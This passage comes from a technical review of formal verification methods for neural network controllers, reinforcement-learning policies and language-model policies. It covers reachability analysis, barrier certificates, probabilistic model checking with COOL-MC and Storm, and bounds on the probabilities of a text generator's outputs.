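The solvers had ten minutes per search, and s could change an input by at most 0.01. They settled most of the Pensieve searches when each input could vary over the middle 60 to 80% of its range, but many more timed out at the full range. These percentages apply to each input separately, so the share of input combinations covered is smaller. For Aurora, the solvers proved all three properties over 70% of each input's range, which is only about 4% of the possible combinations because Aurora has nine inputs. Over the full range, one solver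 found violations of all three properties.

Some violations were large. In a nearly idle network, changing CMARS's inputs by 0.001 raised its allocation from 3 to 29 of the 30 units of capacity. Ordinary performance tests would probably miss that exact case.

The team also checked Pensieve at several stages of training. In the larger version, with 103,174 parameters, violations became rarer as training went on, but a few remained at the end. Some properties that the solvers had proved at one stage were false at a later one, so a proof about the approved version may not hold for a retrained one. A smaller version, with 27,142 parameters, earned nearly the same reward, and the solvers left about 45% fewer searches unsettled, which is a good reason to choose the smaller network if someone intends to verify it.

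Each check covers a single decision. The inputs include histories of recent measurements, and some of the histories that diffRL considers may never occur. A counterexample can therefore be irrelevant, although a proof still holds. A controller that always takes the same action passes every test. The original Aurora used smooth units that many verifiers can't handle, so the Aurora results are for a version retrained with ReLUs. All the actions are quantities, such as rates or amounts, and it is less clear what a "small change" would mean for a choice between sending an email and deleting a file. Zangooei and colleagues point out that diffRL could compare a new controller with a safe older one, but their experiments compare each controller only with itself.

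### When the reference is wrong or the versions differ

Teuber and colleagues assume that the reference network is trustworthy, including its confidence. A proof of equivalence can't justify that assumption. If the reference network gives a wrong answer, an equivalent new network must give the same one, so a correction counts as a deviation. The problem is at least as serious for a monitor that compares a running agent with a model learned from the agent's past runs, because those runs may contain faults that nobody noticed.

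Full agreement is also rare. According to Teuber and colleagues, pruning always changes a network's behaviour somewhere, and half of their questions about the aircraft networks ended in a counterexample. Retraining is often meant to change some answers. A verdict of "not equivalent" is therefore not very informative. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives the example of two compressed networks, one that deviates on 0.5% of inputs and one that deviates on 10%. Both fail a strict test, but the risks are quite different.

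Their tool calculates a minimum share of the region on which the networks stay within the tolerance. This minimum can be far below the true share. In their one-input example, the tool gives 23.6% and an older formula gives 13.9%, but a direct calculation from the same linear bounds gives at least 77.8%. The tool uses a general formula because the direct calculation is much harder with many inputs. The share of the region can also differ greatly from the share of actual use, since the inputs that people send may be concentrated in the small part where the networks disagree.

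A verifier that splits the input region can give more detail by listing the parts where it proved agreement, the parts where it found a counterexample, and the parts it couldn't settle, with a bound on the difference in each. An engineer can then examine the disagreements to decide which version is right, and keep using the old version for the unsettled inputs.

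## Neural networks that act repeatedly on a continuous world

A network that flies a drone works in a closed loop. It reads the drone's position and speed and picks an action, the drone moves, and the network reads the new state. A proof about one pass through the network covers only one action, but a crash can result from a long series of actions that each look reasonable. The specification therefore covers whole runs, for example "the drone never enters this region in the next five seconds". A deviation is a run that violates the specification, and it can start from any of infinitely many states. To look for one, a verifier needs both the network and equations for how the drone moves.

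### Passing a set of states around the loop

Reachability analysis follows all the runs together. Each round has four steps:

1. The program starts with a set that contains every state the system could be in now.
2. It bounds the network's output over this set, with the methods used for a single pass. This gives a set of possible actions.
3. It applies the equations of motion to both sets and gets a set that contains every possible next state.
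4. If the new set touches the unsafe region, the proof fails. Otherwise the program starts the next round from the new set.

The program can also work backwards from the unsafe region to find the states that could lead into it. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that the forward search suits a known set of starting states, while the backward search shows which states are safe to start from in general.

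The sets are over-approximations, and each round starts from the previous round's set, including its errors. For example, suppose x is a car's distance in metres to the right of the lane centre. At each step the network returns a correction u, and the next distance is x + u. The network has learned to halve the distance, so u = −x/2, which two ReLUs can compute as (relu(−x) − relu(x))/2. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre and must stay within 2 metres of it.

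With interval arithmetic, x is between −1 and 1 and u is between −0.5 and 0.5, so x + u is between −1.5 and 1.5, although the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. Interval arithmetic doesn't track how u depends on x, so the computed range includes a car that is 1 metre to the right and steers further right. The next round starts from this wider range and widens it by another 50%. A zonotope keeps most of the dependence between x and u and adds noise terms only for the two ReLUs.

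| Round | True distance, at most | Interval arithmetic | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 0.06 |

Interval arithmetic fails to prove the specification in round 2. By round 10, its bounds allow the car to be 58 metres from the centre, although the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

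Errors also build up when the true set of states doesn't fit the shape the program uses. For example, suppose a system with two variables turns every state by 45 degrees around the origin at each step, and the starting set is a square. The smallest upright box around the turned square is √2 times as wide as the original. If the program draws a new box this way at each step, the box is 16 times too wide after eight steps, when the real system is back where it started. Researchers call this the wrapping effect, and Manganaris and colleagues name it as a reason early tools, which used boxes, gave such loose results.

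One remedy is to split the starting set. If the program divides the car's starting range into 29 equal parts and follows each separately, interval arithmetic is precise enough for ten rounds. But a system with four variables that each need 29 parts would need 707,281 runs. The other remedy is to describe the sets better. Many current tools use Taylor models, which represent each variable as a polynomial in the starting values plus a small interval for the error. This preserves the connections between variables from round to round.

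### The 2026 competition

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 systems. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, the usual winner of the competition for single passes, to closed loops. The other tools are CORA, JuliaReach and immrax. The organisers don't rank them. Six of the systems show the range of results:

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Requirement | Result |
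|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | Keep a safe distance for 5 s | All four tools proved it |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 of 500 | Reach a small target within 10 s | Three tools proved it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | Settle at a given height within 5 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 of 64 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
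| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | The same | All four tools proved it |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | No tool proved or refuted it |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the most answers, with 14 proofs and seven refutations each. CORA first simulates random runs, and if one breaks the specification, it recomputes that run with sets, because rounding could make an ordinary simulation wrong. Three tools each took under seven seconds to refute the specification for an airplane with 12 state variables.

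The docking problem resembles the car example. CORA's simulated runs look stable, but its computed set "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear specification in the competition. In another problem, a network balances a pole on a cart for ten seconds, acting every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500 rounds. CORA proved the property in this problem for a starting set with 40% of the intended width in each of four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the intended volume.

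Splitting the starting set into 1,024 parts helped CROWN-Reach with the quadrotor, but the run took 58 minutes. CORA took 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions.

The two navigation networks are the same size but were trained differently. Robust training adjusts the weights for whole sets of nearby states instead of single ones. CORA needed 412 seconds for the standard network and 2.3 seconds for the robust one, so a developer who wants a proof has good reason to plan for it during training.

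Some verdicts depend on how the tool models the loop. In most of the problems, the network acts at fixed intervals, but immrax assumes that it reacts continuously. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range, but immrax refuted this under that assumption.

The systems are small, with controllers that have at most about a thousand units and 12 inputs. The tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them.

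### Exact answers and undecidability

None of these proofs covers more than 40 seconds. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) studies the problem without a time limit. The agent is a ReLU network, and its environment may respond to each action in several ways, each described by a piecewise linear function. The paper proves that whether such a system ever reaches a given kind of state is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every system. This is true even with a single starting state and an environment that responds to each action in only one way.

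The proof shows that the loop can imitate any Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can run any computer program. The state of the loop stores the tape on each side of the machine's head as the digits of a real number, with the nearest symbol first. To add the symbol 2 to the front of a tape stored as 0.1, the system computes (2 + 0.1)/10 = 0.21. To remove it, the system multiplies by 10 and subtracts the whole part. ReLU networks can do this arithmetic. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches a certain state is then the same as deciding whether the program halts, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do that.

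The result leaves more room than it may seem to:

- A program that checks runs of one step, then two, then three will eventually find a violation if there is one. What cannot exist is a general method that also confirms every true "never".
- Particular systems can still have easy proofs. The car's distance halves at every step, so it never leaves the lane, however long it drives.
- The proof needs numbers with unlimited digits. A controller whose state consists of six 64-bit numbers has 2^384 states, or about 4 × 10^115. The question is decidable for such a system, though nobody could list the states.

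The question becomes decidable, even for real numbers, when the number of steps is limited. Akintunde and colleagues used bounded CTL, in which every temporal operator covers a fixed number of steps. They proved that checking a bounded CTL property is in coNExpTime, which means that every violation has evidence that a program can check in exponential time. They also proved that the problem is PSpace-hard, which means that it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Plain safety for k steps is easier to check: it is coNP-complete, like proving a property of a single pass through the network, because one bad run is enough to refute it.

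Two exact methods were tested. One encodes all possible runs as a single mixed-integer problem, and the other uses many small problems. Each check had a time limit of one hour.

The first test was a frozen lake with nine tiles, two of which are holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent may slide to either side of its chosen direction. The agent's network has two hidden layers of 32 units. Both methods proved that the agent avoids the holes for up to eight steps. Solving the single problem took 3,476 seconds at eight steps and ran out of time at nine. Solving the small problems took 10 seconds at eight steps and 111 at ten. The time roughly tripled with each extra step because each move has three possible results. Both methods quickly refuted the claim that the agent always reaches the goal by a given step.

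The lake is more useful as a test of the tool than as an example of how best to check such an agent. A program could run the network once on each of the nine tiles and search the resulting graph to determine whether the agent is safe for any number of steps.

The aircraft test has a truly continuous state. VerticalCAS advises a pilot every second on whether to climb or descend, using nine networks that each have five hidden layers of 20 units. The pilot may follow the advice with any of three accelerations. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the specification requires a vertical gap of more than 100 feet after k seconds, for k up to 10. If the pilot's aircraft starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, it always keeps the gap. At 22.5 feet per second, the program found a run in which the gap shrinks to 97.7 feet after three seconds. The two aircraft were still 22 seconds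 from meeting horizontally, so this run breaks the specification but is not a near collision.

Here the single problem was usually faster. For the slowest descent, the single problem took half a second at ten steps, while the small problems took 170 seconds. Both slowed down near the boundary between safe and unsafe starting conditions, and at a descent of 43.5 feet per second neither finished ten steps within the hour.

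The 2026 competition includes a version of this system, but its tools fix the pilot's acceleration in advance. At 22.5 feet per second, they proved that the system was safe for the middle acceleration, while CORA and CROWN-Reach showed that it was unsafe for the worst one. A safety proof for one acceleration is therefore little evidence of safety for another.

### Grouping states by predicates

A finite model that covers every behaviour of the continuous system can give answers that hold however long the system runs, if a program can build such a model. Predicate abstraction starts with a list of statements about states and groups together the states for which the same statements are true. With n statements there are at most 2^n groups. These groups form a coarse model, as in counterexample-guided refinement, and the network's actions determine the transitions between them.

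For the car, the statement "the distance is at most 1 metre" is enough. The network halves the distance, so a car that satisfies the statement will continue to satisfy it. The car starts within 1 metre and therefore stays in its lane forever. If the program ignored the network and allowed any correction of up to half a metre, a car at 1 metre could move to 1.5, and the proof would fail.

Marcel Vinzent and colleagues included the network in this way in 2022. According to *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023), their method did better than predicate abstraction that ignores the policy, and it was more widely applicable than listing states or bounded model checking. But a person has to supply the statements, the network's weights and a formal model of the task. If they leave out a statement the proof needs, the method can't prove the system safe, even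 if it is. Most of the optimisations work only for ReLUs.

### Grids and ranges of probability

If the policy picks actions at random, or the system is subject to random disturbances, states in one group can have different probabilities for what happens next. An interval Markov decision process records a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes this as an alternative to computing exact probabilities for a finite model.

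In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) apply it to neural networks that sample their actions from a probability distribution. They group states into polyhedra, use mixed-integer programming to bound the probability of each action within a group, and compute a proven upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps.

For example, suppose that in one group the policy takes a fatal action with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the exact state, and otherwise stays in the group. The worst-case probability of a fatal action within three steps is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 0.66. If the program can split off a part where the probability is at most 0.2, and the system stays in that part, the bound for that part falls to 1 − 0.8^3, or about 0.49. Bacci and Parker found that without such splitting the ranges are often too wide to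 be useful.

A simpler way to form groups is to lay a grid over the state space, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 10 cells per variable, 6 variables give 10^6 cells, which a computer can handle. A hundred variables give 10^100, which no computer could store, and a 32 × 32 pixel colour image, which has 3,072 values, would give 10^3072. Larger cells reduce the count but widen the ranges, and researchers disagree about whether a coarse model of the whole world could be accurate enough to be useful.

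The transitions need even more memory. For 10^6 cells, a full table has up to 10^12 entries for each action. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the table by storing a separate list for each variable. With six variables, each cell needs six lists of 10 entries instead of one list of a million. This works if chance affects each variable independently.

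The method learns the ranges from recorded transitions, so it needs a limit on how sharply the system's response can change but not the equations of motion. Its guarantee holds with a confidence the user chooses. The method used up to 23 times less memory than an ordinary grid, and its guaranteed probabilities of success were up to 25 percentage points higher. However, the largest system had four variables. Separate lists reduce the memory needed for each cell, but a hundred variables would still need 10^100 cells.

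### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without a grid. It is a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every starting state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
- No single step takes the system from a state where B is at most 0 to one where it is above 0.

The system can then never become unsafe, because it cannot cross the barrier. The states where B is at most 0 form an inductive invariant, like the formula IC3 found for the office assistant, but over real numbers.

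For the car, B = x² − 1 works. It is at most 0 within 1 metre of the centre and above 0 beyond 2 metres, and it never rises because each step divides x² by 4. For the turning square, B = x² + y² − 2 works because turning a state doesn't change its distance from the origin. In both examples a single formula covers all time, while the boxes keep growing.

Finding B is the difficult part. Manganaris and colleagues describe how researchers train a neural network to serve as B, with a penalty for each sampled state where it breaks a condition. The trained network may still break a condition at an unsampled state, or the chosen kind of network may be unable to represent any valid barrier. Some methods therefore use an SMT solver to search for a state where the network breaks a condition, add that state to the training data and train again. The certificate is proven once the solver shows that no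 such state exists.

The solver needs the equations of motion for this check. Without them, a barrier learned from recorded runs is evidence of safety but not a proof. The check is still hard in high dimensions, even without a grid, because the solver must prove that the conditions hold for every state in a continuous region, and both B and the controller may be neural networks.

Barriers also prove only that a system stays within bounds. A related certificate, the Lyapunov function, proves that a system eventually settles, because the function's value keeps falling until the system reaches its resting state. Requirements such as "visit the charging station again and again" usually need other methods. If the search for a barrier fails, that doesn't show whether the controller is unsafe or the search missed a valid function.

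## Checking a learned policy in a finite task

Researchers train and compare policies on many tasks that have finitely many states, and checking a policy in these tasks requires neither grids nor barriers. For example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has 25 positions, at most ten units of fuel, and a passenger who is either on board or not. A program can run the policy once in every state the taxi reaches, then calculate the probability of failure over any number of steps without approximating the network.

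### From a policy to a Markov chain

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, built a tool that does this by connecting two existing programs. One is OpenAI Gym, a collection of practice environments for policies that learn by trial and error. The other is Storm, a probabilistic model checker. A check has four steps:

1. The user writes the environment as an MDP in the modelling language of PRISM, along with a PCTL property such as "the taxi runs out of fuel with probability at most 0.01".
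2. A neural network learns a policy, either in Gym or in a simulator based on the MDP.
3. COOL-MC gives the network the starting state, reads off the action with the highest score, and adds only the states to which that action can lead. It does the same for each new state until there are none left.
4. No choices of action remain, so the result is a Markov chain. Storm computes the probability of the property on the whole chain.

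The calculation is short enough to do by hand for a slippery frozen lake with six tiles. Tiles 1, 2 and 3 form the top row, and 4, 5 and 6 form the bottom row. The agent starts on tile 1, the goal is tile 3, and tile 5 is a hole. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. If a move would take it off the lake, it stays where it is.

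Suppose the network picks "right" on tiles 1 and 2 and "up" on tile 4. From tile 2, the agent then reaches the goal, slides into the hole or stays, each with probability 1/3. Let x1, x2 and x4 be the probabilities of ever falling in from each tile:

x1 = (x1 + x2 + x4)/3

x2 = (x2 + 1)/3

x4 = (x1 + x4 + 1)/3

The second equation gives x2 = 1/2, and the third gives x4 = (1 + x1)/2. Putting both into the first gives x1 = 2/3. Other policies lead to other chains:

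| Policy | On tile 1 | On tile 2 | On tile 4 | Probability of falling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | right | right | up | 2/3 |
| Careful | right | up | left | 0 |
| Careful, with one mistake | right | up | up | 1/2 |

The careful policy steers the agent against the edge of the lake, so the agent can only slide sideways to safe tiles. It always reaches the goal but needs 15 moves on average, while a run of the direct policy ends after four. A single wrong action on tile 4 raises the risk from 0 to 1/2. None of the three policies reaches tile 6, so COOL-MC would not run the network there, and a wrong action on that tile would make no difference.

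### Computed and estimated probabilities

The usual alternative is to simulate many runs and count the failures. With 100 runs of the direct policy, the estimate would typically be between 57% and 76%. Narrowing that range to one percentage point either side would take about 8,500 runs. For the careful policy, even 1,000 runs without a fall are compatible with a risk of up to 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Calculating the risk from the chain gives exactly 0, because none of the chain's transitions leads into the hole.

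Sampling does not need a list of states. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, point out that its memory use stays constant as the model grows, and that it easily handles models with billions of states. Sampling returns an average and a confidence interval, and the interval is sound only if the statistical method used to compute it is sound. According to Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, many tools use unsound methods and are wrong more often than their stated error rates.

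Computed probabilities can also be wrong, though for different reasons. For large chains, Storm usually starts from a rough guess and improves it in rounds. Suppose that at each step a system stays in the same state with probability 0.999999 and otherwise fails or finishes with equal probability. The risk that it eventually fails is 1/2, but a program that starts at 0 and stops once a round changes the answer by less than a millionth would stop after one round and return 0.0000005.

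In *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020) tested several settings on 96 problems. The default setting solved 73 and gave four answers off by more than 0.1%. With exact fractions, Storm gave no wrong answers but solved only 43 problems, because the fractions grow very long. Storm can also approach the answer from above and below at once, which corrects the stopping rule and adds little time.

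### The size of the network and the number of states

COOL-MC treats the network as a black box and only needs its output for one state at a time, whereas the verifiers in the previous sections follow sets of inputs through the layers. A network with a thousand times as many parameters takes longer to produce each output, but the chain is no harder to analyse. Because it only uses the network's outputs, the method also works with any architecture, while Bacci and Parker's mixed-integer encoding of a policy works only with certain kinds of network.

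The number of reachable states is what limits the method. Gross and colleagues ran these checks on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Task | States in the MDP | States in the chain | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 16 tiles | 17 | 14 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 s | under 1 s |
| Crazy Climber (Atari game) | 57,344 | 8,193 | 175 s | under 1 s |
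| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 6,619 s | failed |

The trained taxi policy visits only 3% of the states that some policy could reach. In collision avoidance, the policy hardly reduces the number of states. An agent and two obstacles share an n × n grid, so their positions can combine in n^6 ways, and the chain contains all of them. The policy does reduce the number of transitions, from 119 million to 29 million on the smaller grid, which was enough for Storm to finish, although it had run out of memory on the full MDP. A 20 × 20 grid would have 64 million states.

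Building the chain takes most of the time, but for small tasks a check is quick enough to repeat after each change to the network. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) repeats the check for a policy that chooses treatments in a model of intensive care, removing the network's input features one at a time and recomputing the probability of survival. Removing one feature lowers that probability more than removing any other, and a separate measure ranks the same feature as the most important in 93.4% of states.

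### Decision diagrams that hold probabilities

COOL-MC visits and stores the states one by one. PRISM and Storm can also work symbolically on probabilistic models, using multi-terminal binary decision diagrams (MTBDDs). An MTBDD is a BDD whose leaves can hold any number instead of only 0 and 1. Suppose a taxi model has 20 yes/no variables, and a move fails with probability 0.3 on a wet road and 0.1 on a dry one. A table listing the failure probability for every state has about a million entries, while the MTBDD needs only one test, for whether the road is wet, and two leaves. The full table of transition probabilities can be stored as an MTBDD in the same way.

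Such diagrams can be very compact. In *Symbolic Representations and Analysis of Large Probabilistic Systems*, Miner and Parker report an analysis of Markov chains from benchmark circuits, the largest with more than 10^27 states. They explain that the diagrams stay small because the program builds them directly from a structured description, such as a few rules that apply to many states at once.

The results are harder to store than the model, because every state has its own probability of failure. Under the direct policy on the small lake, the three tiles have risks of 2/3, 1/2 and 5/6, so merging equal leaves saves no space. PRISM's default engine therefore keeps the model as a diagram and the results in an ordinary array, according to PRISM's *Computation engines*.

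A neural policy tends to destroy the regularity that keeps the model's diagram small. For each action, the chain combines the environment's transitions with the set of states in which the network picks that action. If the policy is "brake when the road is wet", this set adds a single test. If the network's choice depends on a weighted combination of all 20 variables, the set's diagram may have to test every variable and may need a great many nodes, as with the weighted sums that have exponentially large BDDs. The set also has no short description in the PRISM language that a program could translate into an MTBDD. Querying the network produces an explicit list of states and actions, and Hensel and colleagues say that turning such a list into an MTBDD is inefficient.

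If a policy picks its actions at random, the diagram could also need about as many leaves as there are states. A deterministic policy only selects among probabilities that already occur in the environment, but a random one can mix them in different proportions in every state. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2020) names many distinct probabilities as a case in which MTBDDs are inefficient.

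PRISM's documentation recommends its explicit engine for unstructured lists of states and for models in which few of the possible states are reachable. The taxi policy's chain probably fits both descriptions. Storm's *Engines* similarly recommends explicit matrices for asymmetrical models of moderate size, and decision diagrams for large, structured ones.

Some learned policies may still be regular enough to represent as decision diagrams, particularly if the tests in the diagram suit the task. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) note that BDDs of controllers are usually larger than decision trees. A BDD splits each number into bits, tests them in a fixed order, and has no good way to exploit states in which the action doesn't matter. Their diagrams instead test comparisons, such as "temperature at most 20", and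 shrink further by ignoring irrelevant states. On standard problems, this closed an average of 88% of the size gap between BDDs and decision trees. However, the method needs the controller's decisions in advance, so someone would still have to query a neural policy state by state.

### Language models in place of the policy

Because the policy can be a black box, it can be a language model. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) extended COOL-MC to such policies in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*. The tool writes each state into a prompt that explains the task and requests the name of one action. A parser extracts the action from the reply, and if it finds no valid one, the tool uses a default action or reports an error. The chain then grows as before. The researchers fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always gives the same reply.

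The table gives the computed probability of failure for five small open models on three tasks, with the number of states in the chain in brackets. The last row is for neural networks trained on the tasks.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the lake | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
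| Gemma 3n, E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral, 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Trained network | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading because its policy can never reach the goal. The chain has only four states, and the goal is at least six moves from the start. Its four states and ten transitions are exactly what would result if the model answered "up" everywhere and the agent slid back and forth along the top edge without ever falling in. A better property would require the agent to reach the goal without falling in, which PCTL can express with the "until" operator. The zeros for the trader have the same weakness, because a trader who never buys anything can't go bankrupt.

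DeepSeek's zero for the taxi should also be interpreted with caution. Two of its replies were faulty in a chain of only six states, so the result depends partly on how the tool handles bad replies. Storm always verifies the combination of prompt, model and parser, and a different wording of the prompt could produce a different chain.

Build time can depend more on how long the language model takes to reply than on the number of states. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its 17-state chain for the lake took over four hours to build, compared with three seconds for Gemma 3n's.

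The five models are weak by current standards, so their failure rates are weak evidence about newer ones. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, used Storm's results on seven small tasks to check language models' answers to questions about single states, such as which action is best or which of two states is safer. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests and a mid-sized model 70%, while a model with a billion parameters did worse than random guessing. They caution that a model that names the best action in a test may still fail to reach the goal when it acts over a whole run.

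### Language models that write the policy

A language model can also write a small policy network in advance, which avoids querying the language model in every state. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (November 2026) had two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, write all the weights of such networks as plain numbers. The models received the environment's PRISM code, the property and the shape of the network. The networks were not trained.

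This is possible because ReLUs can express exact rules about whole numbers. For example, relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4) is 1 if the taxi has at least 4 units of fuel and 0 otherwise. Another unit can combine several such conditions, and a large weight from that unit to an action's output makes the network choose that action.

The language model first writes the network's weights and lists a few sample states with the action the network should take in each. A program checks these against the network. The language model then receives the states in which, according to Storm, the network's action is not optimal, and edits the weights. Finally, COOL-MC builds the chain and Storm computes the probability of the property. If the probability is too low, the language model receives the result and a sample of the network's decisions and edits the weights again.

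Gross tested three environments: the frozen lake with 17 states, a taxi task with 8,560 and a stock market with 14,551. Each environment was run three times with each of two language models, for 18 runs in total. In every run, the first network already reached the highest probability any policy can achieve, 0.822 for the lake and 1 for the other two. The largest networks had two layers of 32 units. The lake and the PRISM models are public, so they, or policies for them, may have been in the language models' training data.

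A harder requirement was that the taxi complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger while it had less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs ended with a network that satisfied this with probability 1. In one run with DeepSeek, the first network met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. The second step raised this share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from the model checker restored it to 1.

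In the six-tile lake, a wrong action on tile 6 lowers the share of correct actions but doesn't affect the risk, because the agent never gets there. A wrong action on tile 4 affects the risk greatly. In a task without chance events, one wrong action on the only path the taxi takes can change the probability from 1 to 0. Counting correct decisions is therefore a poor substitute for checking the chain, even when the count covers every state.

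Gross also took the six taxi networks written for two jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two that failed had been flawless on the original task, whose runs end before the third job begins.

### The conditions for a valid result

The task must be finite and small enough to list, and its model must be correct. On the six-tile lake, the careful policy is safe only because the agent never slides backwards. If it slides backwards with probability 0.01, and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.33, the risk of falling in rises from 0 to about 8%. COOL-MC doesn't check the model against the environment in which the policy trained, so a policy can pass its test on a model that differs slightly from that environment.

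The policy must also be memoryless, meaning its action depends only on the current state. A language model that keeps a conversation history breaks this condition. An engineer could make the history part of the state, but the number of states would grow quickly. On the 16-tile lake, the last five positions alone have about a million combinations, although the agent can't produce all of them.

Finally, these tools assume a deterministic policy. Fixing the seed makes a language model deterministic, but the proof then holds only for that seed, and a user with a different seed may get a different action. Gross notes that cloud services can vary their output even when the model always selects the most likely word. The networks in that study are unaffected because their weights are fixed once the language model has written them. For a language model that samples its actions, the Markov chain would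 need the probability of each action in each state. The 2025 tool ran its models through a program called Ollama, which did not provide the word probabilities needed to calculate these.

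## Checking the probabilities of a text generator

A language model that samples its output can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it makes sense to ask how probable a bad answer is. Anyone with the model's weights can obtain the probabilities needed to work this out. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of one. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most probable tokens, and higher values make the probabilities more even.

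### Prefixes as states

Text generation is a Markov chain if each state contains all the text so far, called a prefix. Each transition adds one token, with the probability the model assigns to it. The model's dependence on earlier text is not a problem in principle, because the state includes all of that text. But every different prefix needs its own state, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, sequences of 20 tokens.

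The chain is a tree, so it has no loops. A program can therefore calculate the probabilities in a single pass from the finished texts back to the prompt, instead of repeatedly refining an estimate, as Storm usually does on large chains.

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, build only the likely part of the tree and keep a record of how much probability they leave out:

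1. From each prefix, the program follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5%. It diverts the remaining probability to a dead-end state, or sink, called "low probability". Whole branches go there too once their total probability falls below 0.0001.
2. Prefixes that break the grammar of the output format go to a sink called "invalid". Texts that are still unfinished after 20 tokens go to one called "truncated".
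3. The program labels each finished text, for example by whether it obeys a rule. PRISM then computes the PCTL property "the probability of eventually reaching this label".
4. If too much probability is in the first sink, the program ranks the pruned branches by how likely the model is to enter them, expands the top few and runs PRISM again. This adapts counterexample-guided refinement to Markov chains.
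5. If some texts break the rule, the program finds the most probable one. The path with the largest product of probabilities is also the one with the smallest sum of −log p, so an ordinary shortest-path algorithm can find it.

Suppose a model plans how to make a metal part. The plan should start with casting, may then include milling, and may end with grinding. To keep the tree small, the program follows only tokens with a probability of at least 5%.

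| Output | Probability | Order |
|---|---|---|
| cast, end | 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.135 | right |
| cast, mill, end | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684 | right |
| grind, cast, end | 0.06 × 0.90 × 1 = 0.054 | wrong |
| everything diverted | 0.127 | unknown |

### What the interval proves

The computed probability of a correct order is 0.135 + 0.684 = 0.819. Spieker and colleagues prove that the true probability of any property of finished texts is at least the computed value, and at most that value plus the diverted probability. The lower limit holds because every path in the tree is a real output with its original probability. The upper limit would be reached if all the diverted outputs would have had the property. Probability in the "invalid" sink doesn't count towards the upper limit, since no continuation can repair a prefix that breaks the grammar. In the example, the model therefore writes a correctly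 ordered plan with probability between 0.819 and 0.946, and a misordered one with probability between 0.054 and 0.181.

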